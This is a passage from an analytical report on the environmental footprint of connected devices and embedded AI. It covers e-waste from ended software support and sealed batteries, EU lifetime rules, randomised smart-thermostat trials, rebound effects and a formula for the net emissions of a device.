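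The amount of waste from expired software is uncertain. Kenney (2026), in *Software Support Drives The Growing E-Waste Problem*, cites an estimate by the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, that expired software and cloud services have caused 1.7 billion pounds of e-waste since 2014. That is about 770,000 tonnes, or 64,000 tonnes a year, which is roughly 0.1% of the world's e-waste in 2022. Connected devices account for only part of it, because the group's list includes Windows 10 computers, phones and e-readers. The estimate is too high if many owners keep using unsupported devices, though the list may also miss many products that would raise the total.

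### Sealed batteries

Rechargeable lithium-ion batteries lose capacity with age and use. A small cell typically lasts about 500 full charges before it holds noticeably less energy, so wireless earphones that need charging every day reach that point in about 16 months. If the case is glued shut, the owner has to accept shorter playing time or buy a new pair, even though the chips and speakers could last for years.

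A sensor with a sealed, non-rechargeable battery has a more definite limit:

lifetime = energy in the battery ÷ average power

A common coin cell holds about 0.65 watt-hours. A device that draws an average of 0.1 milliwatts would drain it in 6,500 hours, or about nine months. Embedded AI can prolong the life of the whole device by reducing its energy use. The 1.7- to 6.9-fold energy saving that Karic and colleagues measured would extend nine months to between 15 months and five years. For the same number in use, sensors that last nine months would produce up to seven times as much waste as sensors that last five years. The gain disappears if the maker uses the lower power draw to fit a smaller battery, which makes the device cheaper but doesn't extend its life.

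### The cost of repair

Repair makes financial sense if each extra year of use costs less than a year of use from a new product. A $700 washing machine that lasts twelve years costs about $58 a year. If a $150 repair keeps the old one running for four more years, those years cost $37.50 each, so repair is cheaper. A $25 smart plug that lasts five years costs $5 a year. If a technician who charges $60 an hour spends half an hour repairing the old one, the repair costs $30. Even if it then works for four more years, those years cost $7.50 each, so a new plug is cheaper.

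Cheaper hardware makes this worse. The technician would have to charge less than $20 to compete with the $25 plug, and less than $10 if the plug's price halved. Because a technician's time doesn't get cheaper along with chips, falling prices can shorten the lives of devices as well as increase their sales.

Repair can be hard to access as well as expensive. WWF's *Fast Phones* (2025) lists inconvenient, hard-to-reach repair among the barriers to keeping phones in circulation, and the ITU counts limited repair options among the main reasons e-waste is growing.

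### Electronics in short-lived goods

Electronics also become waste early when makers put them into things that people don't keep long. A child outgrows a pair of light-up shoes within months, though the lights could work for years. Adding electronics also turns the whole object into e-waste, so a 200-gram running shirt with a 10-gram sensor sewn in counts as 210 grams of e-waste. Neither a textile recycler nor an electronics recycler has a use for both the cloth and the sensor.

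Many owners do not think of such objects as electronics. Resource Recycling quotes Magdalena Charytanowicz of the WEEE Forum, an international association of e-waste collection schemes, who calls this waste "hidden in plain sight". (WEEE stands for waste electrical and electronic equipment.)

The association has since studied cheap gadgets, which it calls "fast tech", more closely. *‘Fast Tech’ Fuels Growing E-Waste Concern* (WEEE Forum, 2026) reports on its survey of 10,245 adults in 12 European countries, 78% of whom had bought such a gadget within the past year. Of the buyers, 58% recalled using one for six months or less, and 39% recalled discarding one without using it, after a single use, or within a month. In Ireland the latter figure was 44%, according to *WEEE Ireland says almost half of Irish consumers discard ‘fast tech’* (Kitson, 2026).

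These percentages are shares of people, not of gadgets, so someone who bought ten gadgets and quickly threw one away is part of the 58%. If every buyer had bought ten and everyone in the 58% had discarded only one early, fewer than 6% of the gadgets would have been short-lived. The survey is good evidence that early disposal is common, but it doesn't provide enough information to calculate an average lifetime.

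The answers about motives are more informative. Of the respondents, 55% gave low price as a reason to buy and 61% were satisfied overall, so most did not feel cheated when a gadget broke. Although 80% said they would have paid more for a longer-lasting version of at least some products, 59% would replace a broken gadget with another cheap one. The 59% figure is probably the better guide to behaviour, since respondents could say they would have paid more without having to spend anything.

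Among buyers, 29% kept unwanted gadgets at home, 23% put them in household rubbish and 21% put them in plastics recycling, with some giving more than one answer. Of those who used only waste bins, 21% said they did so to protect the environment.

These gadgets are mostly cables, earphones, decorative lights, small fans, disposable vapes and toys, judging by Recycling Magazine's *International E-Waste Day highlights fast tech*. Few of them contain AI. The survey therefore shows how people treat very cheap electronics, and they might treat products with cheap embedded AI the same way. It does not show that adding AI makes people discard a product sooner. A toy that talks back could hold a child's interest for longer than a silent one, or the child could tire of it just as quickly.

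### Rules on lifetime and collection

European governments have adopted separate rules for most of these causes. Several are recent or have yet to take full effect.

| Rule | Cause it addresses | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | End of software support | Reporting duties since September 2026, support periods from December 2027 |
| EU Batteries Regulation | Sealed batteries | Replaceable batteries from February 2027 |
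| EU ecodesign rules for phones and tablets | Worn batteries, lack of spare parts and updates | In effect since June 2025 |
| EU right-to-repair directive | Cost and availability of repair | Member states had to apply it from July 2026 |
| EU e-waste directive | Poor collection after disposal | In effect, with a review due by the end of 2026 |
| Bans on disposable vapes | Electronics in short-lived goods | Belgium since January 2025, United Kingdom since June 2025 |

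#### Software support

The Cyber Resilience Act became law in 2024. Makers have had to report security flaws since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). The remaining duties apply from December 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU publishes guidance on new cybersecurity rules for connected devices*. From then on, makers must provide security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter, and tell buyers when support will end. Telling buyers this date would remedy the lack of information that the FTC found.

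The act will probably extend device lifetimes less than "five years of support" suggests. It requires makers to fix security flaws, which is different from keeping an app or a cloud service running. The early Nest thermostats would easily have met a five-year minimum. Belkin would have had to provide security fixes for the ten recent Wemo models for longer, but it might still have been free to close the app. Five years is also close to the average lifetime estimated above, so the minimum would mainly help products that lose support unusually early. Developers worry about the cost, and one quoted in Tsai's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) calls the requirements "extremely heavy" and complains that the five years start again with every purchase.

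American law is less definite. FTC staff argue that failing to disclose support periods may break existing consumer law, but Consumer Reports' *Should Humane’s Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?* points out that the law does not clearly set how long support must last. Refunds may also settle a case without keeping the product in use. Ecobee, which makes home controls, plans to end the smart features of its Switch+ light switch in 2027 and will compensate owners, according to MobileSyrup's *Ecobee to end Switch+ smart light switch features, offers compensation* (2026).

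#### Batteries and repair

From 18 February 2027, the Batteries Regulation requires makers to let users remove and replace portable batteries in most products. One of the exceptions is for devices used mainly in wet conditions, which only need a battery that a professional can replace. Suppose the battery in a pair of headphones lasts two years and everything else lasts six. Six years of use would take three pairs if the battery is sealed, but only one pair and three batteries in total if it is replaceable. That saving depends on owners buying new batteries, and no sales data can yet show whether they will.

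The ecodesign rules for phones and tablets require batteries to keep at least 80% of their capacity after 800 charging cycles. Makers must also supply important spare parts for seven years after a model leaves the market, and software updates for at least five. Combining these requirements suits products that can fail in several ways, but the rules cover few of the connected devices discussed here. A broader EU law from 2024 allows similar requirements for other goods, and the Commission's 2025 work plan scheduled a repairability rule for consumer electronics and small appliances for 2027. Phones that met the phone rules when they took effect are only about 18 months old, too young to show whether they last longer.

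The right-to-repair directive obliges makers to repair certain products, including washing machines, refrigerators, vacuum cleaners and phones, at a reasonable price even after the guarantee expires. Covering these products makes sense for reducing waste by weight, and it could help when a heavy appliance's electronics fail early. Most cheap sensors and toys are not covered, and even a reasonably priced repair of a $25 plug would cost more than a new one.

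#### Collection

The e-waste directive makes producers pay for collecting and recycling their products. Collection in the EU has risen since 2015, but so have sales, so it is hard to tell how much the directive contributed. Zero Waste Europe's *What you need to know about e-waste* (2025) notes that the Commission's own evaluation found large differences between national schemes. In 2024 Bulgaria collected 18.9 kg of e-waste per person and Cyprus 4.7 kg, according to The Brussels Times. Poland missed the main collection target in 2023 but met the alternative one by collecting 85% of the e-waste generated that year, as Eurostat (2025) reports.

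Better collection does not make devices last longer. In *Rewiring Producer Responsibility for E-Waste*, a brief for the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of campaign groups, Hauschke (2026) objects that producers' fees pay almost entirely for handling waste rather than preventing it. Hauschke proposes a separate contribution for repair and reuse, with lower fees for durable products and higher fees for wasteful ones. In WebWire's *WEEE need to talk about prevention to fix Europe’s e-waste rules*, organisations complain that collection can even work against reuse, because repairable products get damaged on the way or go to recycling too early.

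For cheap gadgets, whether the seller pays the fee at all matters more than its size. The WEEE Forum says that some companies selling online never register with national schemes, which then have to handle the waste without their fees. The Forum's members would gain from stricter enforcement, and so would every producer who already pays. The European Commission has to finish its review of the WEEE Directive by 31 December 2026, according to Recovery Worldwide's *WEEE Forum calls for overhaul of EU e-waste management policies*.

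#### Vapes

A ban on disposable vapes removes a short-lived product from shops, but its effect on waste depends on how long people keep the replacement. Someone who discards one 50-gram disposable vape a week produces 2.6 kg of waste a year. If that person switches to a refillable vape of the same weight, keeps it for six months and uses one 5-gram refill a week, the total falls to 0.36 kg. With a new device every month, it is 0.86 kg. If the refillable vape is so cheap that the user throws it away after a week, the ban does not reduce waste. There is still little evidence from countries with bans, and sales of disposables alone would be a misleading measure of success.

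### How embedded AI can make products last longer

A device that runs its model on its own chip depends less on its maker's servers. If the AI Pin had been able to answer simple requests locally, some of its functions would have kept working after the shutdown, as the Wemo switches did in homes with HomeKit. Local processing helps only if the owner can also control the device locally. A thermostat that runs its own model is still hard to use if every setting requires an app that no longer exists.

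Embedded AI can also help a product last longer. Many phones learn when their owner usually unplugs them in the morning and hold the battery at about 80% until shortly before then, because lithium-ion cells age faster when they stay full. The maker can add this feature through a software update. But updates can also shorten a product's life. Kenney notes that people sometimes abandon working devices because newer software runs badly on them. A growing AI model could cause the same problem on a chip with little memory.

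Predicting faults in heavy equipment would save the most waste by weight. A worn bearing changes the way a motor vibrates, and a small model on a sensor can detect the change before the bearing destroys the motor. A 20 kg motor that lasts ten years produces an average of 2 kg of waste a year, and a 100-gram sensor that lasts five years produces 20 grams. The sensor makes up for its weight if it extends the motor's life by about five weeks. On a 1 kg household fan that lasts five years, the same sensor would have to add almost seven months.

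A warning is useful only if a repair follows. A factory will usually pay for a new bearing to save an expensive motor, but the owner of a cheap fan will probably buy another fan. If a false alarm leads the factory to replace a sound motor after nine years instead of ten, waste rises by about 220 grams a year, eleven times what the sensor adds.

New sensors can also keep old equipment in use. A factory can clip a small camera with a dial-reading model to a mechanical pressure gauge and get digital readings without buying a digital gauge. This avoids waste if the factory would otherwise have replaced the gauge, but if workers would have kept reading it by eye, the camera adds another device that will eventually be discarded.

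## What connected devices save in practice, and how much rebound takes back

A sensor that prevents a motor from failing reduces waste, but most of the savings makers promise from connected devices are in energy. They promise the largest savings in buildings, where devices can turn down heating, cooling and lighting that nobody needs. Savings in field trials tend to be smaller than advertised, because people use the devices differently from how engineers expect and some advertised figures are measured against an unrealistic baseline.

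### Heating and cooling empty rooms

Occupancy-based controls are often said to cut a building's energy use by 20–40%. When sensors detect nobody in a room, the heating, ventilation and air-conditioning (HVAC) system lets the temperature drift and supplies less fresh air.

The saving depends on how often the room is empty. Suppose an HVAC system serves a meeting room for ten hours a day and, without the control, would use the same amount of energy every hour. If the room is empty for six of those hours and the control cuts energy use in the empty hours by 40%, the saving is 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%. In an open-plan office that is empty for only one hour in ten, the same control saves 4%.

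The origin of the 20–40% range is unclear, but sensor makers advertise similar numbers. Butlr, which sells occupancy sensors, promises that an office on a fixed schedule can run its HVAC system for 10–20% less time, and up to 40% less in spaces where use varies a lot. These figures are for running time, and HVAC is only part of a building's energy use. If HVAC accounts for 40% of an office's energy use and falls in proportion to running time, a 10–20% cut in running time would save 4–8% of the building's energy, and a 40% cut in every room would save 16%.

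Butlr also cites an average saving of 22% in meeting rooms, the same figure the building-controls company Schneider Electric found in a test. According to Facilities Dive, Schneider Electric put sensors in meeting rooms and connected them to a system that adjusted the temperature to match occupancy. The headline of Schneider Electric's *New Study Finds Occupancy-Based Control and Automation Solutions Cut Office Energy Use* (2025) gives 22% as the saving for offices, but the text applies it only to the meeting rooms. If those rooms use a tenth of an office's energy, the whole office would save about 2%.

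The 22% is therefore a measured saving, though it comes from a company that sells the equipment and from rooms that often stand empty. Butlr's ranges are savings the company promises. Much of the academic evidence is modelled. *A longitudinal field study of sensor-driven occupancy-centric HVAC controls* describes earlier research as mostly computer simulations and small field tests, because suitable sensors were scarce and hard to connect to existing building systems. Cameras with embedded AI may solve the sensor problem, but Calautit, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards intelligent building energy systems* that researchers still often judge them on their computer vision performance instead of on the building's energy use. A saving of 20–40% is plausible for a room that is usually empty, but none of this evidence establishes it for a whole building.

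### Smart thermostats in randomised trials

Researchers have tested smart thermostats more rigorously. In 2019, Ecobee advertised savings of up to 23% on heating and cooling, and Nest advertised 10–12% on heating and 15% on cooling, according to *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022). The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates savings of about 8% of a household's bills, or $50 a year, according to the journalist Sofia Quaglia.

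Ecobee compared its thermostat with one that holds the same temperature day and night, so a family that already turned down the heating at bedtime could expect to save less. Nest compared early buyers of its thermostat with people who had joined the same energy-monitoring programme but had not bought one. Early buyers may have been cutting their energy use in other ways too, which would make the thermostat's savings look larger than they were.

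A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance decides who is offered a thermostat. Brandon and colleagues analysed two such trials with 1,385 volunteer households in California. About half were offered a free Honeywell thermostat with professional installation, and the rest kept their existing thermostats. The new thermostat followed a schedule, worked with a phone app and showed owners how their settings compared with those of similar households. Meters recorded electricity use hourly and gas use daily for 18 months from July 2012.

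Only 73% of the households that received the offer ended up with a thermostat. Comparing just those homes with the control group would bring back the original problem, because some households had chosen to decline. The researchers instead used the random offer to work out the effect in homes that installed one. In simplified form:

effect of the thermostat = difference between the offered group and the control group ÷ share of the offered group that installed it

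For example, if homes offered the thermostat used 3% less energy and 73% of them installed it, the saving in the homes that installed it would be 3 ÷ 0.73 = 4.1%.

Electricity use fell by an estimated 0.09% and gas use rose by an estimated 1.70%, neither statistically different from zero. Engineering manuals that utilities use to plan subsidies had predicted savings of 1.3% for electricity and 4.0% for gas in these homes. Given the standard errors, the estimates are consistent with anything from a 4% saving to a 4% increase in electricity use, and from a 2% saving to a 6% increase in gas use. The gas result contradicts the manuals' prediction because that range excludes a 4.0% saving. Brandon and colleagues say their most detailed estimates contradict the electricity prediction too, but the standard errors they report look too large for that.

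Other trials have found savings. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the utility that supplied these homes, later ran a larger trial, the *Smart Thermostat Study*, which began in 2014. The company offered free thermostats to several thousand randomly chosen homes and compared them with two thousand similar homes that received no offer. Brandon and colleagues put the savings in PG&E's research and one other careful study at about 1 to 6%. Their own trials are also compatible with a saving of 1 or 2%.

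The evidence covers only some homes and thermostats. The trials by Brandon and colleagues included only homeowners with central air conditioning in a fairly mild part of the United States. Some newer thermostats use the location of the owner's phone to turn down the heating when everyone is out, which the 2012 model could not do automatically.

### What owners do with the controls

Brandon and colleagues examined nearly four million records from 372 of the thermostats to find out why the savings were missing. Most owners had programmed a sensible schedule. The average heating setting was about 64°F (18°C), lower than the 68°F the US Department of Energy recommends, and the average cooling setting was slightly higher than recommended. But owners overrode the schedule about 1.7 times a day, usually to make the home warmer in winter or cooler in summer. The app made this easier because they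 could do it without getting out of bed.

A small override can cancel a large part of the saving. Suppose it is 6°C outside and a household keeps its home at 20°C all day. Heat loss is roughly proportional to the difference between indoors and outdoors, so it amounts to 14 × 24 = 336 degree-hours a day. A schedule that lowers the temperature to 16°C for eight hours, while everyone is out, saves 4 × 8 = 32 degree-hours, or 9.5%. If the household then heats the home to 21°C for the other 16 hours, it loses half the saving. At 22°C, it loses all of it. (The example ignores the time the house takes to cool down and warm up.)

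The thermostat records fit this explanation. In the larger of the two trials, households that programmed more temperature changes than the median used 8% less gas than the control group, while the 10% with the most overrides used about 32% more. But households chose these habits themselves, so the comparison does not show how much the habits changed gas use. Households without thermostat records used about 12% more gas than the control group, and some of them had never received the thermostat, so the groups must have differed in other ways. Overrides probably explain only part of the missing saving. The engineers' unrealistic baseline may explain another part, and that part would not be rebound.

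Owners override their thermostats' automatic settings less when they have a reason to leave them alone. Blonz and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with Ecobee of a feature that adjusts the thermostat as electricity prices change during the day. The feature reduced air conditioning in the most expensive afternoon hours, and customers seldom overrode it. Brandon and colleagues also found a 4% fall in electricity use on the 18 days when PG&E asked its customers to save power. Such savings help the grid when it is under most strain, but moving cooling from the afternoon to the morning doesn't necessarily reduce total electricity use.

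### When the control system uses more than it saves

A home with many controls also has many devices that draw power all day. Louis, Calo and colleagues (2015), in *Environmental impacts and benefits of smart home automation*, assessed a Finnish home energy management system, which measures and controls a household's electricity use. They concluded that the system saved less energy than its devices consumed, mostly because of its smart plugs, even though they assumed it would cut the household's energy use by 12%.

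Whether a smart plug saves energy depends on what its owner plugs into it. A plug that draws one watt uses 8.8 kWh a year. To offset that, it has to switch off a one-kilowatt heater for nine hours a year when it would otherwise run unnecessarily, or a five-watt lamp for about 1,750 hours. Ten such plugs use 88 kWh a year, so a home that consumes 3,000 kWh has to save 2.9% to offset them.

*Life cycle impact assessment of home energy management systems (HEMS)* (Louis and Pongrácz, 2017), a second Finnish assessment, found that more automation could be counter-productive because the sensors, automation system and computers use electricity themselves. In the worst case, the system raised the environmental impact of a one-person household by 15% and that of a five-person household by 3%. A home needs roughly the same sensors however many people live in it, so the system adds a larger percentage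 to the smaller footprint of someone living alone. In several categories of environmental impact, making the equipment did more harm than using it.

The Finnish assessments are calculations, and at least one real-life test had the opposite result. *Impacts of home energy management systems on electricity consumption (2021)* reports that such systems reduced total electricity use in ten Finnish homes. Ten homes are too few to show what a typical household would save. The test and the calculations are compatible, because Louis and Pongrácz object to a high level of automation, and a system that controls only the heating and hot water could still save electricity.

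### How life-cycle studies represent users

A life-cycle assessment of a smart home needs a figure for the energy the household will save, and researchers often have to assume one. In *Operationalising user behaviour*, Tippe, Wigger and colleagues (2025) examined how ten such assessments arrived at that figure. Some used a theory of behaviour or rebound, some relied on models or published findings about behaviour, and others applied average figures. Tippe and colleagues conclude that the choice of method can change an assessment's result by several orders of magnitude.

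One of the ten, by Weigel and colleagues, shows how much the result can depend on the assumed savings. Over its life, a German smart meter causes 558 kg CO2e, compared with 211 kg for an ordinary meter. Weigel and colleagues took an average energy saving of 1.8% from a government study and also allowed for savings in the wider energy system. With these savings, the meters reduce emissions by 23.9 Mt over 20 years. Without any savings, each smart meter causes 347 kg more than an ordinary one.

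Pohl and colleagues calculated several scenarios for smart heating in a German flat. Over five years, a 6% cut in heating avoids a net 381 kg of emissions, while a 20% cut avoids 3,423 kg. Each percentage point adds about 217 kg to the net saving, so heating must fall by just over 4% before the system reduces emissions overall. The thermostat trials aren't directly comparable because they express savings as a share of all the electricity or gas a home uses, not just its heating. But a saving of 1 to 6% is close enough to this threshold that the owner's habits decide whether emissions fall. Even the 20% cut did not offset the resource depletion and ecosystem toxicity caused by manufacturing the equipment.

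In a later study, Pohl and colleagues surveyed people who owned smart-home systems. Owning a system with smart heating lowered emissions in 55% of cases. The average reduction was only 35 kg per person per year, and results varied widely between households, with a standard deviation of 240 kg. Many of these systems probably increased emissions, even though the average effect was a saving.

Savings can also fade. Van Dam and colleagues included a scenario in which a household saves 8% for the first six months and 4% for the following year, then returns to its old habits. The early savings still exceeded the energy needed to make and run the equipment. A trial lasting only a few months would miss the decline and overestimate lifetime savings.

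Tippe and colleagues want engineers to work with social scientists, who have studied how people live with these devices. This would improve the assumptions, but it cannot replace measurement. Three of the ten assessments, all by Walzberg and colleagues, also left out manufacturing. In *Evaluating the carbon impact of smart homes with a Home Assistant plugin*, Defoy and Navez (2026) say that most research on smart homes leaves it out too. Their plugin for Home Assistant, a home-control program, shows owners the electricity each device uses alongside Pirson and Bol's estimates of embodied emissions.

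### Sensors in truck tyres

Businesses may have stronger reasons than households to act on sensor readings. A haulage company with hundreds of trucks pays for all their fuel and tyres, and its drivers gain no comfort from ignoring a tyre-pressure warning.

Ingemarsdotter and colleagues (2021) compared the current system for heavy-truck tyres in Sweden with one in which sensors monitor the tyres and send data to the companies that use and maintain them. They estimated what the data could save at each stage of a tyre's life. After counting the impact of the hardware and data processing, they found that the system with sensors had a 4% lower environmental impact.

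A soft tyre deforms more as it rolls, which wastes fuel and wears the tyre out faster, so a pressure warning from a sensor can save both fuel and rubber. Sensor data on a tyre's condition can also help a company remove it before the structure under the tread is too damaged for retreading. Retreading replaces the worn outer layer and keeps the rest. Suppose a 60 kg tyre has 15 kg of tread. Two new tyres take 120 kg of material, but one new tyre and one retread take 75 kg, or 38% less.

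Even a small fuel saving can outweigh the emissions from making the sensors. A hypothetical truck that burns 30,000 litres of diesel a year emits about 80 tonnes of CO2. If better tyre pressure saves 0.5% of the fuel, it avoids 400 kg a year. Making ten sensors would emit 30 kg, using the corrected estimate of 3 kg for the occupancy sensor described earlier, and the fuel saving would offset that in about a month. Including the equipment that receives and processes the data would lengthen that time.

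The 4% result is still a calculation of what the data could achieve if several companies acted on it. The truck owner has to remove the tyre, someone has to collect it, and a retreader has to find it worth processing. *Circular economy in a business eco-system*, the Swedish innovation agency Vinnova's summary of a project on tyre sensors and recycling, describes retreading as having great potential to save resources but being difficult to put into practice. If half the expected savings failed to appear, the 4% net benefit could easily become a net loss.

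Direct rebound is probably small here. A haulage company does not send trucks on longer routes because their tyres last longer. Lower costs could eventually reduce freight prices and increase freight traffic, but tyres are only one of many costs, so the sensors would have little effect on prices.

### More cleaning, more comfort and more money to spend

Rebound in use is easiest to see when a device takes over a chore. In the classic case, washing machines, households came to expect cleaner clothes and washed them more often instead of doing the same laundry in less time. Vrain, Bieser and Wilson, in *How home automation reshapes household time use and energy demand*, looked for a similar effect with robot vacuum cleaners. They studied ten households in and around Oxford for a month before the robots arrived, during a month-long trial, and again 15 to 18 months later. The households kept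 cleaning diaries, smart plugs measured electricity use, and the robot's app recorded its running time. At the follow-up, the researchers asked about cleaning during the previous week.

| Average per household per week | Before | During the trial | 15–18 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cleanings | 6 | 32% more | 4% fewer |
| Total cleaning time, including the robot | 52 minutes | 189% more | 44% more |
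| Time people spent cleaning | 52 minutes | 45% less | 31% less |
| Electricity for cleaning | 0.38 kWh | 0.37 kWh | 0.43 kWh |

During the trial, the robots saved people 24 minutes a week but only 0.01 kWh of electricity. If the households had cleaned only as often as before, and each cleaning had used as much electricity as in the trial, they would have used about 0.28 kWh a week and saved 0.10 kWh. Rebound cancelled about 90% of that expected saving.

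That figure is only a rough illustration. Six of the plugs had missing data for the month before the trial, so the researchers estimated electricity use from the cleaners' rated power and the diaries. A difference of 0.01 kWh is too small to be meaningful given those estimates. One household that went back to its old vacuum cleaner also accounts for much of the higher average at the follow-up. The increase in cleaning during the trial is more convincing because the diaries and the app recorded it directly, though novelty caused part of the increase. One participant admitted making more of an effort during the trial and later using the robot only when the floor needed it.

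The robots also replaced some sweeping and mopping by hand, which uses no electricity, so they added electricity use that is not, strictly speaking, a rebound. People now had to tidy the floor before the robot started and free it when it got stuck, and one participant spent more than two hours in a week supervising it.

How people use the time they save also affects energy use. In the Oxford study they mostly did other housework, worked or relaxed, and few of these activities used much energy. The diaries covered only cleaning, so the researchers could not calculate the total effect. Vrain and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Mizobuchi and Hiroaki in which people with robot vacuum cleaners spent more time on other cleaning and on cooking, and their households used more energy overall.

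Saved money, like saved time, can lead to new emissions. Suppose a thermostat saves a household $50 a year on gas priced at $1.50 per therm, the unit American utilities use. The household burns 33 fewer therms, which avoids about 177 kg of CO2. If it spends the $50 on goods that cause 0.3 kg per dollar, it adds 15 kg and cancels 8% of the reduction. If it puts the money towards a flight that causes 1.5 kg per dollar, it adds 75 kg and cancels 42%.

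In a simulation of 100 smart homes in Ontario, Walzberg and colleagues estimated that households saved an average of 37.80 Canadian dollars. Spending that money cancelled only about 5% of the reduction in emissions. Van Dam and colleagues note that a device that costs more than it saves leaves the household with no extra money to spend, so its rebound can be smaller than that of a device that pays for itself.

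### How large rebound is, and whether the estimates apply

The best evidence on direct rebound comes from heating, cooling and cars. Sorrell concluded that households in rich countries probably lose less than 30% of the expected saving to direct rebound, and perhaps closer to 10% for cars. Economy-wide estimates are higher. In *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021) reviewed studies that used very different methods and found broadly consistent evidence that economy-wide rebound may cancel more than half of the expected energy savings. They also found that global energy models leave out many causes of rebound, so forecasts based on them may underestimate future demand. Santetti's later estimate for the United States, described at the start, is close to 100%.

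These estimates apply only loosely to connected devices. Many studies of direct rebound measure how people respond when a service becomes cheaper, as heating does after a household installs a more efficient boiler. A control that turns off the heating in an empty house does not make it cheaper to heat the house when the family is home. If people respond only to price, the control should therefore cause less direct rebound than the boiler.

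But connected devices also reduce effort. A phone app makes it easier to turn up the heating, and a robot makes it easier to clean the floor every day. Studies based on fuel prices do not measure this response, which can be much larger than 30%, as the Oxford households suggest. An automatic control, such as an occupancy sensor in a meeting room, gives people fewer opportunities to respond this way than an app does.

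The economy-wide estimates have a different limitation, which is that they include efficiency gains in heavy industry, where cheaper energy can lower prices and increase production. A better home thermostat does not make steel cheaper to produce, but some economy-wide rebound is still likely because its owner has money left over to spend and lower demand for gas may reduce the price for other users. Brockway and colleagues' figure of more than half is a reasonable warning for a technology that spreads through many industries, but it does not measure the rebound from any particular device.

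Analysts can also count the same rebound twice. Suppose engineers expect a device to save 100 kWh, direct rebound is 20%, and economy-wide rebound, which includes the direct part, is 50%. Meter readings in a field trial would show a saving of 80 kWh, because they already include the direct rebound. The final saving is 50 kWh, so the analyst should subtract another 30 kWh from the trial result. Applying the full 50% to the measured 80 kWh would give 40 kWh, which is too low.

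### Devices with little or nothing to save

A device cannot save more energy than the equipment it controls or replaces would have used. If a home needs 10,000 kWh a year for heating, a thermostat that saves 2% saves 200 kWh. The Oxford households used about 20 kWh a year for vacuuming before they had robots, so even a robot that needed no electricity could save them only that much. At British emission rates, this is less than 6 kg CO2e a year. The most it could save over five years is 28 kg, slightly less than Pirson and Bol's estimate for manufacturing their complex device, which, like the robot, has a motor.

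Lighting now offers less electricity to save than it used to. A nine-watt LED bulb used three hours a day consumes about 10 kWh a year. If a smart version draws half a watt while it waits for commands during the other 21 hours, it adds 3.8 kWh. It would have to cut the hours the light is on by about 40% to break even on electricity. The same control could save much more in a warehouse where large lamps burn all night, or on streetlights that dim when nobody is nearby.

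The saving sometimes depends on what the buyer would have used instead. Vrain and colleagues cite a measurement of 4.8 kWh a week for a robotic lawnmower, or about 125 kWh over a 26-week season. The owner saves fuel if the robot replaces a petrol mower, but all of that electricity is additional if it replaces an unpowered push mower.

Talking toys, automatic pet feeders and robotic companions for pets save no energy. Their rebound cannot be calculated, because the formula divides by the expected saving, which is zero. Their manufacture, electricity use and disposal add to the household's existing emissions and waste. People may still find them enjoyable or convenient, but the savings from thermostats and tyre sensors do not justify making them.

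The distinction matters for any estimate of the total because Transforma Insights expects consumer devices to make up more than half of all connected devices by 2035. Many business devices do not save energy either. Electronic shelf labels, for example, mainly save shop workers from changing prices by hand.

Some products bought for entertainment can also save energy, such as a smart speaker that turns down the heating when its owner asks. The saving is only the heating that would otherwise have stayed on, so a household that already controls its thermostat by phone may save nothing. The speaker's standby electricity must also be subtracted from any saving.

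## How the net effect is calculated

A connected device lowers emissions only if it avoids more than it causes, after allowing for rebound:

net emissions = making + running + disposal − avoided emissions × (1 − R)

Every term covers the device's whole life. The avoided emissions are the saving engineers expect against the baseline, and R is the rebound effect as a fraction. If the saving comes from a field trial instead, R should exclude direct rebound, because the meter readings already include it. A negative result means total emissions fall.

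### A thermostat and a talking toy

Suppose making a smart thermostat emits 5 kg CO2e. The thermostat lasts five years and draws one watt continuously, which adds 2.6 kg a year on a grid that emits 0.3 kg per kilowatt-hour. If disposal adds almost nothing, its lifetime emissions are 5 + 5 × 2.6 = 18 kg. Heating the home emits 2,000 kg a year, or 10,000 kg over five years. To break even, the thermostat must therefore cut heating emissions by 18 ÷ 10,000, or 0.18%.

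With rebound, the requirement becomes

break-even saving = the device's own emissions ÷ [baseline emissions × (1 − R)]

At a rebound of 50%, the thermostat has to save 0.36%. At 100%, no saving is large enough. The table gives the net result over five years in kilograms.

| Expected saving on heating | No rebound | 30% rebound | 50% rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +18 | +18 | +18 |
| 0.18% | 0 | +5 | +9 |
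| 2% | −182 | −122 | −82 |
| 6% | −582 | −402 | −282 |

A talking toy with the same footprint always stays in the first row because it adds 18 kg whatever people do. One hundred million such toys add 1.8 Mt. A better design can bring that total closer to zero but not below it.

An error in the thermostat's manufacturing footprint hardly matters. Doubling the footprint to 10 kg raises the break-even saving only from 0.18% to 0.23%, but an error of one percentage point in the saving changes the result by 100 kg. In the Californian trials described earlier, the best estimate was that gas use rose by 1.7%, although the true effect could have been zero. A rise of that size would add 170 kg, more than nine times the thermostat's own emissions. For devices that control a large energy use, measuring the saving is therefore worth far more effort than refining the footprint of the chip.

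### Choices that decide the answer

#### The baseline

Suppose the thermostat saves 6% compared with one that holds the same temperature day and night, but the family already owns a programmable thermostat that saves 5%. The new device then avoids about 100 kg of emissions over five years instead of 600 kg.

The baseline can also change during the device's life. If the family replaces its gas boiler with a heat pump after two years and cuts its heating emissions by 70%, the five-year baseline falls from 10,000 kg to 5,800 kg, and a 2% saving avoids 116 kg instead of 200 kg.

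*The greenhouse gas (GHG) reduction potential of ICT* (Bieser, Coroamă and colleagues, 2024) reviews how telecoms companies estimate the emissions avoided through information and communication technology (ICT). Some compare emissions before and after a service is introduced. This fixed baseline attributes every change in emissions to the service, including changes with other causes. A projected baseline instead estimates how emissions would have developed without the service. That estimate becomes harder to make as a technology spreads, and some researchers recommend making no claims about avoided emissions once the technology is part of ordinary life. Few people could say, for instance, how much business travel there would be today if video calls had never existed.

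#### The system boundary

The 18 kg covers one thermostat. Pohl and colleagues assessed a whole smart heating system in a German flat, and their results imply that it caused about 920 kg over five years. That system had to cut heating by just over 4% to break even, more than twenty times the cut this thermostat needs. An analyst who counts only the thermostat can therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who counts every device the saving depends on.

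#### The lifetime

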